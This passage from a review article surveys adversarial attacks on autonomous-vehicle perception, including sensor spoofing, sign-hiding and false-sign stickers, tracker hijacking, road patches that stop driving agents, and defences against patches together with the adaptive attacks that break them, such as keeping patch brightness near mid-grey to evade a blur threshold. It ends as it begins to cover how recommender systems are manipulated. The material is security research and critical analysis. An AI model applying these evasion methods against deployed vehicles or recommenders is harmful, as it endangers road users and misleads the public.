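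*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on driving perception from 2019 to 2025. Only seven examined fusion, and three of those manipulated a single type of sensor. Fusion, the vehicle's main safeguard against a fooled sensor, has therefore been tested much less than the sensors themselves. Fifteen of the 48 studies included real-world tests. Sixteen recommended fusion as a defence, but Khan and colleagues found that they often gave no evidence that it would stop the attack in question.

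### Consistency checks and attacks that pass them

To detect attacks, a vehicle can look for measurements that contradict one another. If the camera shows a pedestrian where the LiDAR finds only scattered points, at least one of them is wrong. Other checks need only one sensor. A solid object should block the laser and leave an empty area behind it, and a real car should not suddenly appear from one frame to the next. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) compares sensors on a vehicle that finds its own position with LiDAR. False points can shift the calculated position, but comparing it with data from motion sensors reveals a sudden jump. The best settings for this check are hard to choose when the route is unknown.

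Flooding should be easy to detect, since it leaves a distinctive random pattern. Deciding what the vehicle should do next is harder, because the check cannot show where the missing pedestrian is. Sato and colleagues suggest slowing down. But a vehicle that brakes at every disagreement will also brake for harmless faults, and an attacker could stop it just by jamming one sensor.

Some attacks avoid contradictions between sensors. A camera shows an object's direction much more precisely than its distance. The "frustum attack" of Hallyburton and colleagues places false LiDAR points along the camera's line of sight to a real object. The false object then lines up with the real one in the camera image, so a check that compares only image positions can accept it. Khan and colleagues also cite a 2024 attack by Zhu, Miao and colleagues that used physical objects to interfere with camera, LiDAR and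 radar at once and evaded such checks.

Khan and colleagues then simulated their own attack, in which an infrared laser would project an image of a pedestrian into the camera while false pulses added matching LiDAR points. They pasted a picture of a pedestrian into a recorded street scene and placed a realistic cluster of LiDAR points at the same position. The detector detected the fake pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the scene.

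Khan and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence that the attack would work on a road. They inserted the ideal result of both signals without transmitting either, and they report one example rather than a success rate. A real attacker would have to synchronise the two signals to within 10 to 50 milliseconds and get enough infrared light through the camera's filter. Khan and colleagues call the detector, PointPillars, a fusion model, but Jin and colleagues list it as LiDAR-only. If the version Khan and colleagues used was also LiDAR-only, the LiDAR points alone produced the false pedestrian, and the experiment did not test fusion.

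## Do fooled models make vehicles behave dangerously?

Fooled models can make vehicles behave dangerously, but much less reliably than tests of a model on its own suggest. Other software processes the model's output before the vehicle acts on it, and this software can correct an error or prolong it. In most tests so far, making a vehicle stop or report a false sign was easier than hiding a real sign or steering the vehicle off course.

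### From a wrong detection to a wrong movement

A detector may miss a car in one camera image and find it again in the next. A tracker smooths out such gaps by linking detections of the same object across images, estimating the object's speed and predicting its next position. It usually starts a track only after several detections in a row and deletes it only after several misses in a row, so a brief error may never reach the rest of the software. *ControlLoc*, by Ma, Wang and colleagues, states that an attack on the detector alone must succeed in at least 98% of 60 consecutive images to have a significant effect.

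A planner then chooses a path, often as a list of waypoints, points the vehicle should reach in turn. A controller converts the waypoints into steering, throttle and brake commands. The common PID controller bases each command on the current deviation from the path, the accumulated past deviation and the rate at which the deviation is changing. Some vehicles also have fixed rules that can overrule a model, for example when its waypoints veer too far from the direction of the next GPS target on the route.

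### Hiding signs from commercial cars

Earlier studies had each tried sign attacks on at most one commercial car. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four popular car models from 2023 and 2024, which they do not identify individually. They chose the three published hiding attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) that had worked on unfamiliar recognition models in physical tests. None of the attacks had public code, so the team rebuilt all three with advice from their designers. Under the original test conditions, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE worked about as well as the originals, and the rebuilt SIB worked better.

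The attacks used printed stickers on a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign, with YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate. The researchers tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

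| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked every time and the other 28 never worked, so the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successful attacks kept the same car from detecting the stop sign, but that car still recognised the speed limit sign under every attack.

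Transfer between research models predicted these results poorly. FTE transferred best and had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its designers' tests, but it failed on all four cars. RP2 transferred worst, yet one version fooled a commercial system in every run. Some products may therefore be more vulnerable than research models.

Three runs are weak evidence about any single combination. An attack that works 63% of the time would still fail three times in a row in about 5% of cases. The 84 failures together are much stronger evidence that these attacks rarely work on commercial cars. However, the low speed probably helped the cars, because it gave their software far more chances to detect the sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign at 5 mph, but less than four seconds at 30 mph.

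Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous, because they tested one model from each of four brands but counted every car sold by five.

### Signs that stay in memory

To find out why so many attacks failed, the researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds. They then drove past where it had stood. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after a minute and cleared it only after passing that spot. Ordinary object tracking typically discards an object within three seconds.

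This memory makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. Once the car has detected a real sign, hiding it has no effect, so a hiding attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an appearing attack has to fool the car only once.

Suppose a car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign. A hiding attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each of them succeeds overall with a probability of

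$$0.9^{20}\approx 12\%$$

A false sign that fools the car only 10% of the time at each of them succeeds overall with a probability of

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 88\%$$

In practice, the attack's 20 chances are not independent, because consecutive images look much alike. If the attack either succeeded at all 20 moments or failed at all 20, the overall rates would stay at 90% and 10%. The true effect of memory lies between this case and full independence.

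Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two measures. They divide the distance $d$ from which the car can detect a sign into $n$ segments, and measure the share of images in which the attack succeeds in each segment, $f_i$. If the car travels at speed $v$ and needs a time $t$ to memorise a sign, it has $d/(vt)$ chances to do so. The overall success rates are then

$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}\qquad\text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{d/(nvt)}$$

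for hiding and appearing attacks respectively. For example, a car that travels at 30 mph, detects a sign from 30 metres and needs half a second to memorise it has about 4.5 chances. The hiding attack with 90% success at each chance would then succeed overall 62% of the time, and the false sign with 10% success would do so 38% of the time.

The average success rate over all images doesn't show this difference. Suppose an attack always fails in the far half of the approach and always succeeds in the near half. Its average success rate is 50%, but it works every time as an appearing attack and never as a hiding attack.

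The researchers also filmed printed stop signs outdoors and applied the hiding measure to research models. They averaged the results over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorising times of up to one second.

| Hiding attack | White-box, average over images | White-box, with memory | Unfamiliar models, average over images | Unfamiliar models, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
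| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

In the white-box test, RP2 hid the sign in nearly every image beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of images between 5 and 10 metres. This low success rate at close range would by itself let a car with memory detect the sign in most cases. With memory included, SIB's appearing version scored 87.6% in the white-box test and 64.2% on unfamiliar models. Those scores were well above the hiding version's, although the appearing version had fooled the model in only about a third as many images in the white-box test.

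Memory cannot explain every failed attack on commercial cars, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the only car the attacks fooled had it. Differences between the commercial and surrogate models probably matter too, but outsiders cannot inspect the commercial models to check.

### False signs and false tracks

A later test on production cars supports the prediction that attacks using false signs are easier. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make patterns that look like logos or graffiti but that software recognises as traffic signs. Their attack, DiffSign, succeeded in 97% of tests on the sign recognition of two leading car brands, without access to either system. Memory may not be the only reason this rate is so much higher than the earlier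 6.67%, because the two studies used different attacks.

Both studies measured whether the car recognised a sign, not whether it braked. In many cars, sign recognition only informs the driver. In a separate simulation of an automated vehicle, DiffSign caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time, while older attacks never did.

An attacker can also exploit the tracker's persistence. In the ControlLoc attack, a screen on the back of a car shows an adversarial pattern for a few camera frames. The pattern makes the detector place the car slightly to one side of its true position, so the tracker estimates that the car is moving sideways. When the detector reports the true position again, the tracker has already predicted a different one and cannot match the two. For a short time, the vehicle's software keeps following the false track. A car ahead can seem to leave the lane, which may cause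 a collision, or a parked car can seem to pull out, which may cause an emergency stop.

In recorded street scenes, the attack succeeded in 98.1% of cases and needed 2.8 images on average. Ma and colleagues then mounted a 32-inch screen on a real car and filmed it while driving towards it, by day and at night. The attack misled Baidu Apollo's detector and tracker in 79% of the videos. An earlier attack on trackers never worked in the same test. The attacker needed full knowledge of the detector but only had to know a few of the tracker's settings.

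The researchers fed the false tracks into Apollo in a simulator. The paper's abstract reports collisions in 72.5% of runs and unnecessary emergency stops in 96.3%, while its detailed results give 72.1% and 82.9%. By both sets of figures, most false tracks led to dangerous behaviour when the system relied on cameras, but when LiDAR was the main sensor, it often corrected the error.

### Stopping and steering in simulation

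In an open-loop test, researchers compare a model's output with a recording, so an error doesn't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the output steers the vehicle and changes what the cameras show next. The vehicle may recover from a small error, or drift into a position where it makes larger ones.

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator on three driving agents, complete programs that turn sensor data into driving commands. The attacker had full access to each agent's camera model but not to its controller or rules, and placed one fixed patch on the road. For agents that output waypoints, the stopping patch minimised

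$$\sum_i \|(x_i,y_i)\|^2$$

where $(x_i,y_i)$ is the position of waypoint $i$ relative to the vehicle. Pulling every waypoint towards the vehicle tells the controller to stay put.

The stopping attack worked on all three agents (TCP, NEAT and Rails), using a separate patch for each. A patch of random noise did not stop TCP, and neither did a patch optimised without accounting for the simulator's lighting.

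Steering attacks on TCP and NEAT failed. The patches changed the direction the models chose, but the steering commands hardly changed, because the agents' GPS rules and controllers overrode the models' output. Even when the researchers replaced the model's direction with a constant left turn, the vehicle stayed in its lane. TCP left its lane only after they switched off its GPS rules, and NEAT stayed in its lane even then. On TCP, these rules alone make steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

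A GPS rule blocks a wrong turn but not a needless stop, possibly because GPS data shows where the road leads but not whether it is clear. The study covered only two locations in one town. Rails does not use GPS targets, so it lacks this protection against steering attacks.

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, report much worse results for two other agents in CARLA, Transfuser and Interfuser. They disturbed only the camera images and had no access to the models. They simulated electromagnetic interference, blur caused by sound, and faint digital changes that add ghost objects.

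The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light. A vehicle that finishes the route but hits two others scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.

| Disturbance | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur in every image | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur in every fourth image | 18 | 26.1 |
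| Blur in every eleventh image | 36 | 70 |
| Strong interference in every image | 0.3 | 60 |
| Strong interference in every fourth image | 100 | 12.6 |
| Strong interference in every eleventh image | 21.6 | 100 |

The largest drops in score, of about 98% to 99.9%, can mean either dangerous driving or hardly any driving at all. With blur in every image, Transfuser completed 65% of the route and collected penalties equal to about a dozen collisions with other vehicles. With strong interference in every image, it scored almost as badly but committed no offence, because it covered only 0.3% of the route.

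The results for interference are erratic. Interfuser even did better under some attacks than without one, because it drove so cautiously without an attack that it ran out of time. All the scores come from a single 1,130-metre route, and their exact values suggest one run per setting.

The two studies differ mainly in the attacker's goal. In Wong and colleagues' study, the attacker used a patch at one place on the road to force a particular action, leaving the rest of the image intact. Sahu and colleagues' attacker sought any failure and could corrupt whole images along the entire route. This second attacker needed no knowledge of the model but would need equipment that keeps affecting a moving car's camera. GPS rules offer little help when an agent cannot see the traffic around it.

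The protection against steering attacks may also fail against an attacker who adapts. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, simulated a car that drives ahead of the victim with a screen on its back. A rear camera observes how the victim responds, and software switches between prepared patterns to correct the victim's course. The attack led the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. The researchers report high success rates on both agents tested, including TCP. If TCP ran with its usual GPS rules, a gradual attack with constant corrections can get past a safeguard that stopped a fixed patch.

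Attacks can also work on newer driving models. *ReasonBreak* (2026) tested two versions of Alpamayo, a model that reasons about the scene before it chooses a path. In closed-loop tests, attacks on the path succeeded in 72% of cases against the earlier version and 48% against the later one. Some drives were unsafe even without an attack, and in those the attack tended to make the failure happen sooner.

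A high attack success rate also doesn't imply a high crash rate. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a patch had a 100% success rate against four driving planners in one recorded scene, but the largest increase in any planner's collision rate was from 16.7% to 33.3%. A random pattern also had a 100% success rate against one planner but caused no additional collisions. Over a larger set of scenes, the collision rate was 13.6% with a fixed patch and 38.4% when the attacker could alter every image separately.

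### Tests on physical vehicles

Few tests with real hardware let a fooled camera model control the vehicle. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) did so with a small robot car at walking pace. Each run had five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds of attack.

Overwriting the model's output changed the steering most, by 0.72 on the car's steering scale, compared with 0.42 for projected gradient descent on the camera images and 0.27 for false lane lines from a projector. Only the projector attack works from outside the car, because the others assume that the attacker has broken into its software. An attacker with that access can change the steering commands directly and has little need for adversarial examples. The gradient attack also ran on the car's own processor and cut the frame rate by 68.5%, so the delay may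 have caused some of the steering change.

*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a full-size Audi Q8 to test models that predict the car's path from 97 numbers describing its motion, the lane and nearby road users. Small changes to these numbers moved the end of the predicted path by up to about eight metres. The predictions never reached the controls, so the test does not show how the car would have moved. An attacker would also need to alter the processed data, which a sticker or poster cannot do directly.

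The LiDAR tests in the previous section are more direct evidence of physical danger, since one of them made a small self-driving vehicle hit an inflatable car. For cameras, most of the evidence that a fooled model can lead to a crash still comes from simulation.

### Attacks on public roads

Researchers staged all the attacks in this section, so these studies don't show whether anyone has used an optimised pattern against a vehicle outside research. Such an attack could be hard to recognise, because a car that brakes for a false sign behaves much like one with an ordinary detection error, and the attacker can remove a poster or switch off a screen before anyone investigates. Without the stored camera images, an investigator might be unable to tell an attack from an error.

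People have deliberately disrupted automated vehicles by simpler means. In 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel immobilised robotaxis in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, which required no knowledge of the software.

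## How well do defences for driving cameras hold up?

A defence against adversarial patches can either clean the camera image before it reaches the detector or change the detector itself. Many defences stop patches made for an undefended detector, but attackers who know the defence can often get past it. Some of the more resistant defences are far too slow for a moving car. Most of the evidence comes from photographs of pedestrians, and several defences do much worse on stop signs and cars.

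### What each defence assumes about a patch

Local gradient smoothing (LGS) assumes that brightness changes more sharply between neighbouring pixels in a patch than elsewhere, and suppresses the areas with the sharpest changes. An attacker can respond with a smoother patch. LGS also damages genuine detail. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that LGS lowered a detector's mean average precision on unaltered photographs from 56.2 to 47.2.

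Jedi locates patches by their high entropy, where pixel values vary unpredictably. It completes the outline of the suspicious area and fills it in to match the surroundings. A patch with simpler textures can escape detection. Zmask instead detects unusually strong activity inside the detector's network. Feature norm clipping (FNC) caps such activity without locating the patch.

SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard learn from examples what patches look like. SAC marks suspicious pixels, completes the patch's shape and removes the patch, while the other two detect patches much as an ordinary detector detects cars. All three rely on new patches resembling the examples. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) trained simple patch detectors on one patch at a time, using general photographs. The best detectors were about 99% accurate on the patch they were trained on but only 77% to 80% accurate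 on nine others.

PAD finds patches without needing examples of them. It looks for areas that share little information with their surroundings and react differently to image compression, then outlines those areas with SAM, a general model for dividing images into objects. The method can fail when an ordinary object also stands out from its surroundings.

Generative defences rely on the assumption that a patch looks different from ordinary images. *DIFFender* (2023) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to find the patch and restore the picture underneath. NutNet also uses a generative model to find areas that look unlike clean images. The assumption is weaker for patches that resemble a dog or a cartoon.

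Adversarial training changes the detector and adds no computing time while the car is driving. Its protection depends on the attacks used in training. Some detectors have been trained only on images with small changes to every pixel, while *PBCAT* (2025) proposes training on attacks that someone could physically carry out, including patches.

### The 2025 benchmark

Earlier studies used different patches and settings, so Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 defences under the same conditions in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 types of patch, which they added to photographs of people, giving 94,000 images. The attacker had full access to the detector but did not take the defence into account.

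The table shows how well the nine defences without a mathematical guarantee held up against hiding attacks. The scores are average precision for detecting people, so a higher score means better protection.

| Defence | Average precision, mean | Lowest result | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74 | – | – |
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 | 71 ms |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 | About 30 s |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 | 459 ms |
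| LGS | 71.58 | 29.55 | 832 ms |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.12 | 26.59 | 62 ms |
| SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 | 44 ms |
| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 | 3.4 s |
| Zmask | 56.71 | 6.43 | 417 ms |
| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 | 12.2 s |

The guarantees of the two remaining defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, hold only when the patches are limited in number and size. In a separate test with one patch on YOLOv3, they scored 68.5 and 69.2, while NutNet scored 87.4.

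NutNet had the best mean score and the best worst-case score, but it did not help every detector. YOLOv7 scored 65.14 without a defence and 63.66 with NutNet. The largest gain was for Deformable DETR, whose score rose from 4.56 to 66.56 with NutNet.

Wu and colleagues cite 100 milliseconds as a typical deadline for driving perception. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in that time and more than 400 metres in the 30 seconds that PAD needs for one image. Only NutNet, Ad-YOLO and SAC met the deadline in the benchmark, though faster hardware or better code could allow some of the others to meet it. In Wu and colleagues' own tests, a detector took only 1.1 times as long with LGS as without it.

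PAD also did worse outside the digital test. When Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches with a phone from three to nine metres away, many other defences overtook PAD because it tended to misidentify people as patches and remove them from the image. LGS and NAPGuard still worked well.

### Why finding the patch is not enough

Some earlier studies judged a defence by how accurately it located patches. The usual measure divides the area that the mask and the patch share by the total area that either covers:

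$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{patch pixels masked}}{\text{patch pixels}+\text{other pixels masked}}$$

Suppose a patch has 10,000 pixels. A mask that covers 8,000 of them and nothing else scores 0.8, but the remaining fifth of the patch may still fool the detector. A mask that covers the whole patch and 10,000 pixels of background scores only 0.5, yet it removes the attack and may do no harm if the person remains visible.

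Similarly, in the benchmark, the masks of SAC and PAD had almost the same overlap score against the patch designed by Thys and colleagues (20.9% and 21.4%), but average precision was 52.4 with SAC and 68.4 with PAD. PAD tends to mask too much background, and SAC's masks tend to be too small. NAPGuard located patches best overall, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating patches.

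Defences found large patches more easily than small ones but protected the detector less well against them. One likely reason is that removing a large patch also removes much of the person.

Natural-looking patches are hard to detect, and researchers had attributed this to a lack of fine, high-frequency detail. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in such detail between natural-looking and other patches. They argue that natural-looking patches are hard to detect because they differ more from the patches on which defences were trained. These patches are also weaker attacks. Without any defence, the two natural-looking types left average precision at 71 to 73, compared with 34 to 44 for three conventional types.

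More varied training data helps, though unevenly. Retraining SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on part of the benchmark raised their average precision by a mean of about 15 points. On a type of patch left out of the training data, SAC improved from 4.2 to 71.3, but Ad-YOLO only from 18.3 to 22.4.

### Attacks designed for the defence

As early as 2020, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, found that simple white-box attacks easily broke most defences that clean the image first. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) still describes defences without guarantees as routinely broken by adaptive attacks. Zheng and colleagues' adaptive tests were less one-sided:

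| Defence | Under adaptive attack | Zheng and colleagues' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | Easily bypassed | Attackers can obtain gradients through the patch finder |
| Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard | More affected than PAD | Attackers can also target the patch finder |
| LGS | Bypassed fairly easily | The attacker adds smoothness to the search |
| NutNet | More affected than DIFFender | It lacks DIFFender's randomness |
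| DIFFender | Relatively robust | Randomness makes the search harder |
| Jedi, Zmask | Relatively robust | Hiding the warning signs weakens the patch |
| PAD | Largely unaffected | SAM's complexity makes the search harder |

The explanation for PAD's and DIFFender's robustness is that they make the attacker's search harder. Their robustness may therefore be only gradient masking, as it was for earlier defences based on randomness or diffusion models.

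PAD's slowness also protects it by slowing down attacks, and a faster version for cars would lose some of this protection. An attacker who optimises a patch on 500 photographs, using each one 100 times, has to run the defence 50,000 times. At 30 seconds per run, this takes more than 17 days on one machine. That is a serious obstacle for a researcher with a deadline, but an attacker could use several machines or a faster approximation of PAD, and needs to do the work only once.

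The explanation for Jedi and Zmask is more encouraging because it concerns the patch itself. If a patch needs high entropy to work, an attacker who lowers the entropy also weakens the patch. But this may hold only for small patches, since a larger pattern can have a strong total effect even if each part is weaker.

### One set of clothes against nine defences

In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) first tested how patch size affects FNC. With a patch of the usual size, the defended detector kept an average precision above 53, even under adaptive attack, while an undefended one scored 37. When the patch was 1.5 times as wide and high, the defended detector did no better than an undefended one under adaptive attack. Patches made without knowledge of FNC still failed at that size, so a test using only those patches would have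 missed the problem.

They then made a shirt and trousers printed with a pattern they had optimised against three versions of Faster R-CNN: one undefended, one with FNC and one with adversarial training. Two people wore the clothes and turned in front of a camera. An attack counted as successful in each frame where the detector missed the person.

The clothing attack succeeded in 96.1% of frames without a defence and in 64.8% with adversarial training, the most effective of the nine defences tested. Its success rate was 82.8% against LGS, 87.5% against Jedi and 98.4% against FNC. SAC and NAPGuard did not change the success rate. The attacker had not optimised the clothing pattern against LGS, Jedi, SAC or NAPGuard, so evading them did not require knowledge of them.

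How well adversarial training holds up depends heavily on the attack. Clothes designed to fool the undefended detector fooled the adversarially trained one in only 5.5% of frames, but clothes designed to fool the trained detector did so in 76.6%. It had been trained only on faint changes to every pixel, not on clothes or patches.

### Splitting the image into fine and coarse detail

Three members of that team later proposed a defence meant to handle both patches and clothes. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, call it Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD). It uses a wavelet transform, which separates an image into detail of different sizes but keeps track of where each detail is. For a block of four neighbouring pixels with brightness $a,b$ in the top row and $c,d$ in the bottom row, the transform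 calculates three differences:

$$D^h=\frac{b+d-a-c}{2},\quad D^v=\frac{c+d-a-b}{2},\quad D^d=\frac{a+d-b-c}{2}$$

ASD combines these into one strength, $F=\sqrt{(D^h)^2+(D^v)^2+(D^d)^2}$, and averages it over neighbouring blocks. It blurs the area if the average exceeds a threshold $\theta$ of 0.17. For example, vertical stripes with brightness 0.2 and 0.8 give a strength of 0.6, so ASD blurs them. It then repeats the test on a coarser version of the image to find larger patterns.

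An attacker who knows $\theta$ can avoid triggering the blur by using only brightness values within $\theta/2$ of mid-grey, from 0.415 to 0.585, because the strongest possible stripes then give exactly 0.17. The same holds at coarser levels, because the maximum strength and the threshold both double at each level. This attack reduced average precision with ASD alone to 58.8, while two other adaptive attacks left it near 72.

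Zhang and colleagues therefore combined ASD with an adversarially trained detector, which is meant to resist faint patterns. To avoid triggering the blur, an attacker must use a faint pattern, which may not fool this detector. The table gives average precision for detecting people in digital tests with adaptive attacks on Faster R-CNN. The clothing pattern covers the whole garment.

| Defence | Patch, ordinary detector | Clothes, ordinary detector | Patch, trained detector | Clothes, trained detector |
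|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | 0.2 | 55.5 | 29.1 |
| SAC | 57.7 | 0.3 | 55.5 | 26.1 |
| Jedi | 64.4 | 2.3 | 72.0 | 28.6 |
| LGS | 24.8 | 3.9 | 63.3 | 44.6 |
| NAPGuard | 47.0 | 2.2 | 82.1 | 27.6 |
| ASD | 58.8 | 15.9 | 88.0 | 70.1 |

SAC's 57.7 in the first column seems to contradict the benchmark, in which attackers easily bypassed SAC. The attack used here treated SAC as the identity function when calculating gradients. That is a poor approximation when SAC removes a patch, so the true figure is probably lower. Jedi's results may be too high for the same reason. Even so, Jedi provided almost no protection against clothes.

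The combination of ASD and adversarial training is the most convincing of these defences, because its designers attacked it in three ways and it has a plausible reason to work. It took 56.8 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card, compared with 22.5 for the detector alone. But there is a gap between what the two parts cover. The detector was trained on changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, while a pattern around mid-grey can vary by about 22/255 in each direction without triggering the blur. The grey-range attack failed to exploit this gap, leaving average precision at 92.7, but a better search for such patterns might succeed.

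A test on videos of real clothes adds little support for the combination. The combination detected everyone, but the adversarially trained detector alone scored 99 to 100, and the clothes had been designed to fool an undefended detector.

### Stop signs, traffic lights and cars

The studies by Zheng and Zhang and their colleagues measure whether a detector finds people, usually in separate photographs. Wu and colleagues provide a more direct test for driving. The next table shows how often patches made for an undefended YOLO detector succeeded. The fifth column gives results for a detector trained on attacked stop signs, and the last gives results for Wu and colleagues' own defence, AdROD, in its continuous mode.

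| Object and patch | No defence | LGS | SAC | Trained on stop signs | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, RP2 | 70.1% | 49.0% | 70.1% | 15.3% | 18.0% |
| Stop sign, smooth patch | 37.5% | 41.4% | 37.5% | 9.3% | 15.3% |
| Person, square patch | 58.7% | 29.8% | 12.4% | 64.6% | 8.8% |
| Person, rectangular patch | 68.5% | 56.3% | 63.5% | 67.6% | 17.2% |
| Traffic light, wide patch | 72.9% | 35.1% | 13.1% | 48.3% | 20.2% |
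| Car, fixed patch | 91.3% | 64.8% | 64.4% | 61.4% | 24.7% |

SAC worked well against square patches on people but had no effect on the stop sign attacks. Adversarial training worked very well on stop signs, which it had covered, but not at all on people. A good result on pedestrians therefore doesn't show that a defence will protect a car from a patched sign.

AdROD randomises the detector instead of looking for patches. For each camera frame, a small network makes ten random variants of the detector, and each variant receives a copy of the image with its pixels shuffled differently within small blocks. A patch that fools one variant often fails on another. AdROD keeps confident detections. It also keeps some low-confidence ones on which the variants' outputs differ strongly, because attacks tend to cause such differences.

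In the adaptive tests, the attacker knew how AdROD generates its variants but not the random numbers it would use. Optimising a patch on two sample variants raised the success rate on stop signs from 19.5% to 25.7%. Using ten variants lowered it to 15.3%, and that patch was also much less effective against the undefended detector. Wu and colleagues conclude that a larger set makes the attacker's task harder. The search may also have stopped too early, since ten samples represent the random defence better than two. An attacker could therefore achieve a success rate of at least 25.7%.

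On a small computer of the kind used in vehicles, the detector alone processed 66.9 frames per second, but running all ten variants reduced this to 5.4.

### Detecting an attack over time

AdROD's second mode saves time by running the variants only when a tracked object vanishes abruptly and does not return within three frames. This is suspicious because a real object usually shrinks or passes gradually out of view. The system then runs the variants one after another until it finds the object again. This mode averaged 13.9 frames per second under attack, which meets the 100-millisecond deadline.

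In an outdoor test, a printed patch on a stop sign had no effect on the undefended detector beyond 12 metres, but hid the sign in every frame between eight and four metres. Over the whole approach, the attack succeeded in 2.5% of frames with AdROD in continuous mode and 5.8% in on-demand mode. Protection was weaker in a test with a different camera on a car at 20 km/h. Depending on the patch, the attack's success rate fell from 72–76% to 22–31% in continuous mode and to about 34% in on-demand mode.

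Wu and colleagues also simulated a car that had to stop at a patched sign. The car began to brake after detecting the sign in three frames within a short time. It never missed a stop in either mode at speeds of up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, it occasionally missed one in the on-demand mode, because the tracker had too few frames to detect the sign's disappearance. When the simulation allowed only five to ten frames per second, the car missed more stops at 40 km/h in the on-demand mode but still missed none in the continuous mode.

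AdROD's on-demand mode can detect that an object has vanished only if it has already detected that object at least once. A patch that hid a sign from the moment the sign came into view would therefore never activate the defence. The adaptive tests covered only the continuous mode. AdROD also does not address false objects, although false signs worked better against commercial cars than attacks that hide objects.

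Sahu and colleagues built a detector for attacks on the camera image as a whole. Their network compares the overlapping views of three cameras and two successive frames. It then classifies the current images as normal or as showing one of the three attacks from their driving tests, which were blur, interference and ghost objects. The detector needs only cameras, unlike the cross-checks with LiDAR or radar described earlier. It classified all 4,450 test samples from the CARLA simulator correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample.

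The perfect score comes from a narrow test. The network was trained on the same three attacks used to test it, and Sahu and colleagues did not test patches or an attacker who knew about the detector. They argue that an adaptive attack would need impractically precise sound or radio signals, but that argument does not apply to the ghost objects, which an attacker adds digitally. Methods trained only on normal images could detect the blur but could not reliably distinguish the other two attacks from normal driving.

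The test is also too small to show that false alarms would be rare enough on the road. If the samples are independent, zero false alarms in 1,780 normal samples is compatible with a rate of about 0.17%, or about 120 false alarms an hour at 20 frames per second. Sahu and colleagues suggest that an alarm could hand control to a backup system that parks the vehicle safely, but have not built one.

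## How are recommender systems manipulated?

A recommender system learns from what its users do, and on most websites anyone can become a user. An attacker therefore doesn't need access to the software. Visiting pages, rating products from fake accounts or rewriting a product description may be enough to change what other people see. The methods that work depend on how the system chooses what to recommend.

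### How a recommender chooses items

The simplest systems count co-visits, meaning how often people visit two items in the same session. Lists headed "People who viewed this also viewed" probably work this way. According to Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, such a system calculates the similarity of items $i$ and $j$ as

$$s_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}}{f(w_i,w_j)}$$

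where $w_{ij}$ is the number of joint visits, $w_i$ and $w_j$ are each item's total visits, and $f$ corrects for popularity. YouTube's published formula used the product $w_iw_j$, and Amazon's used its square root. Beside each item, the site shows the handful with the highest similarity to it.

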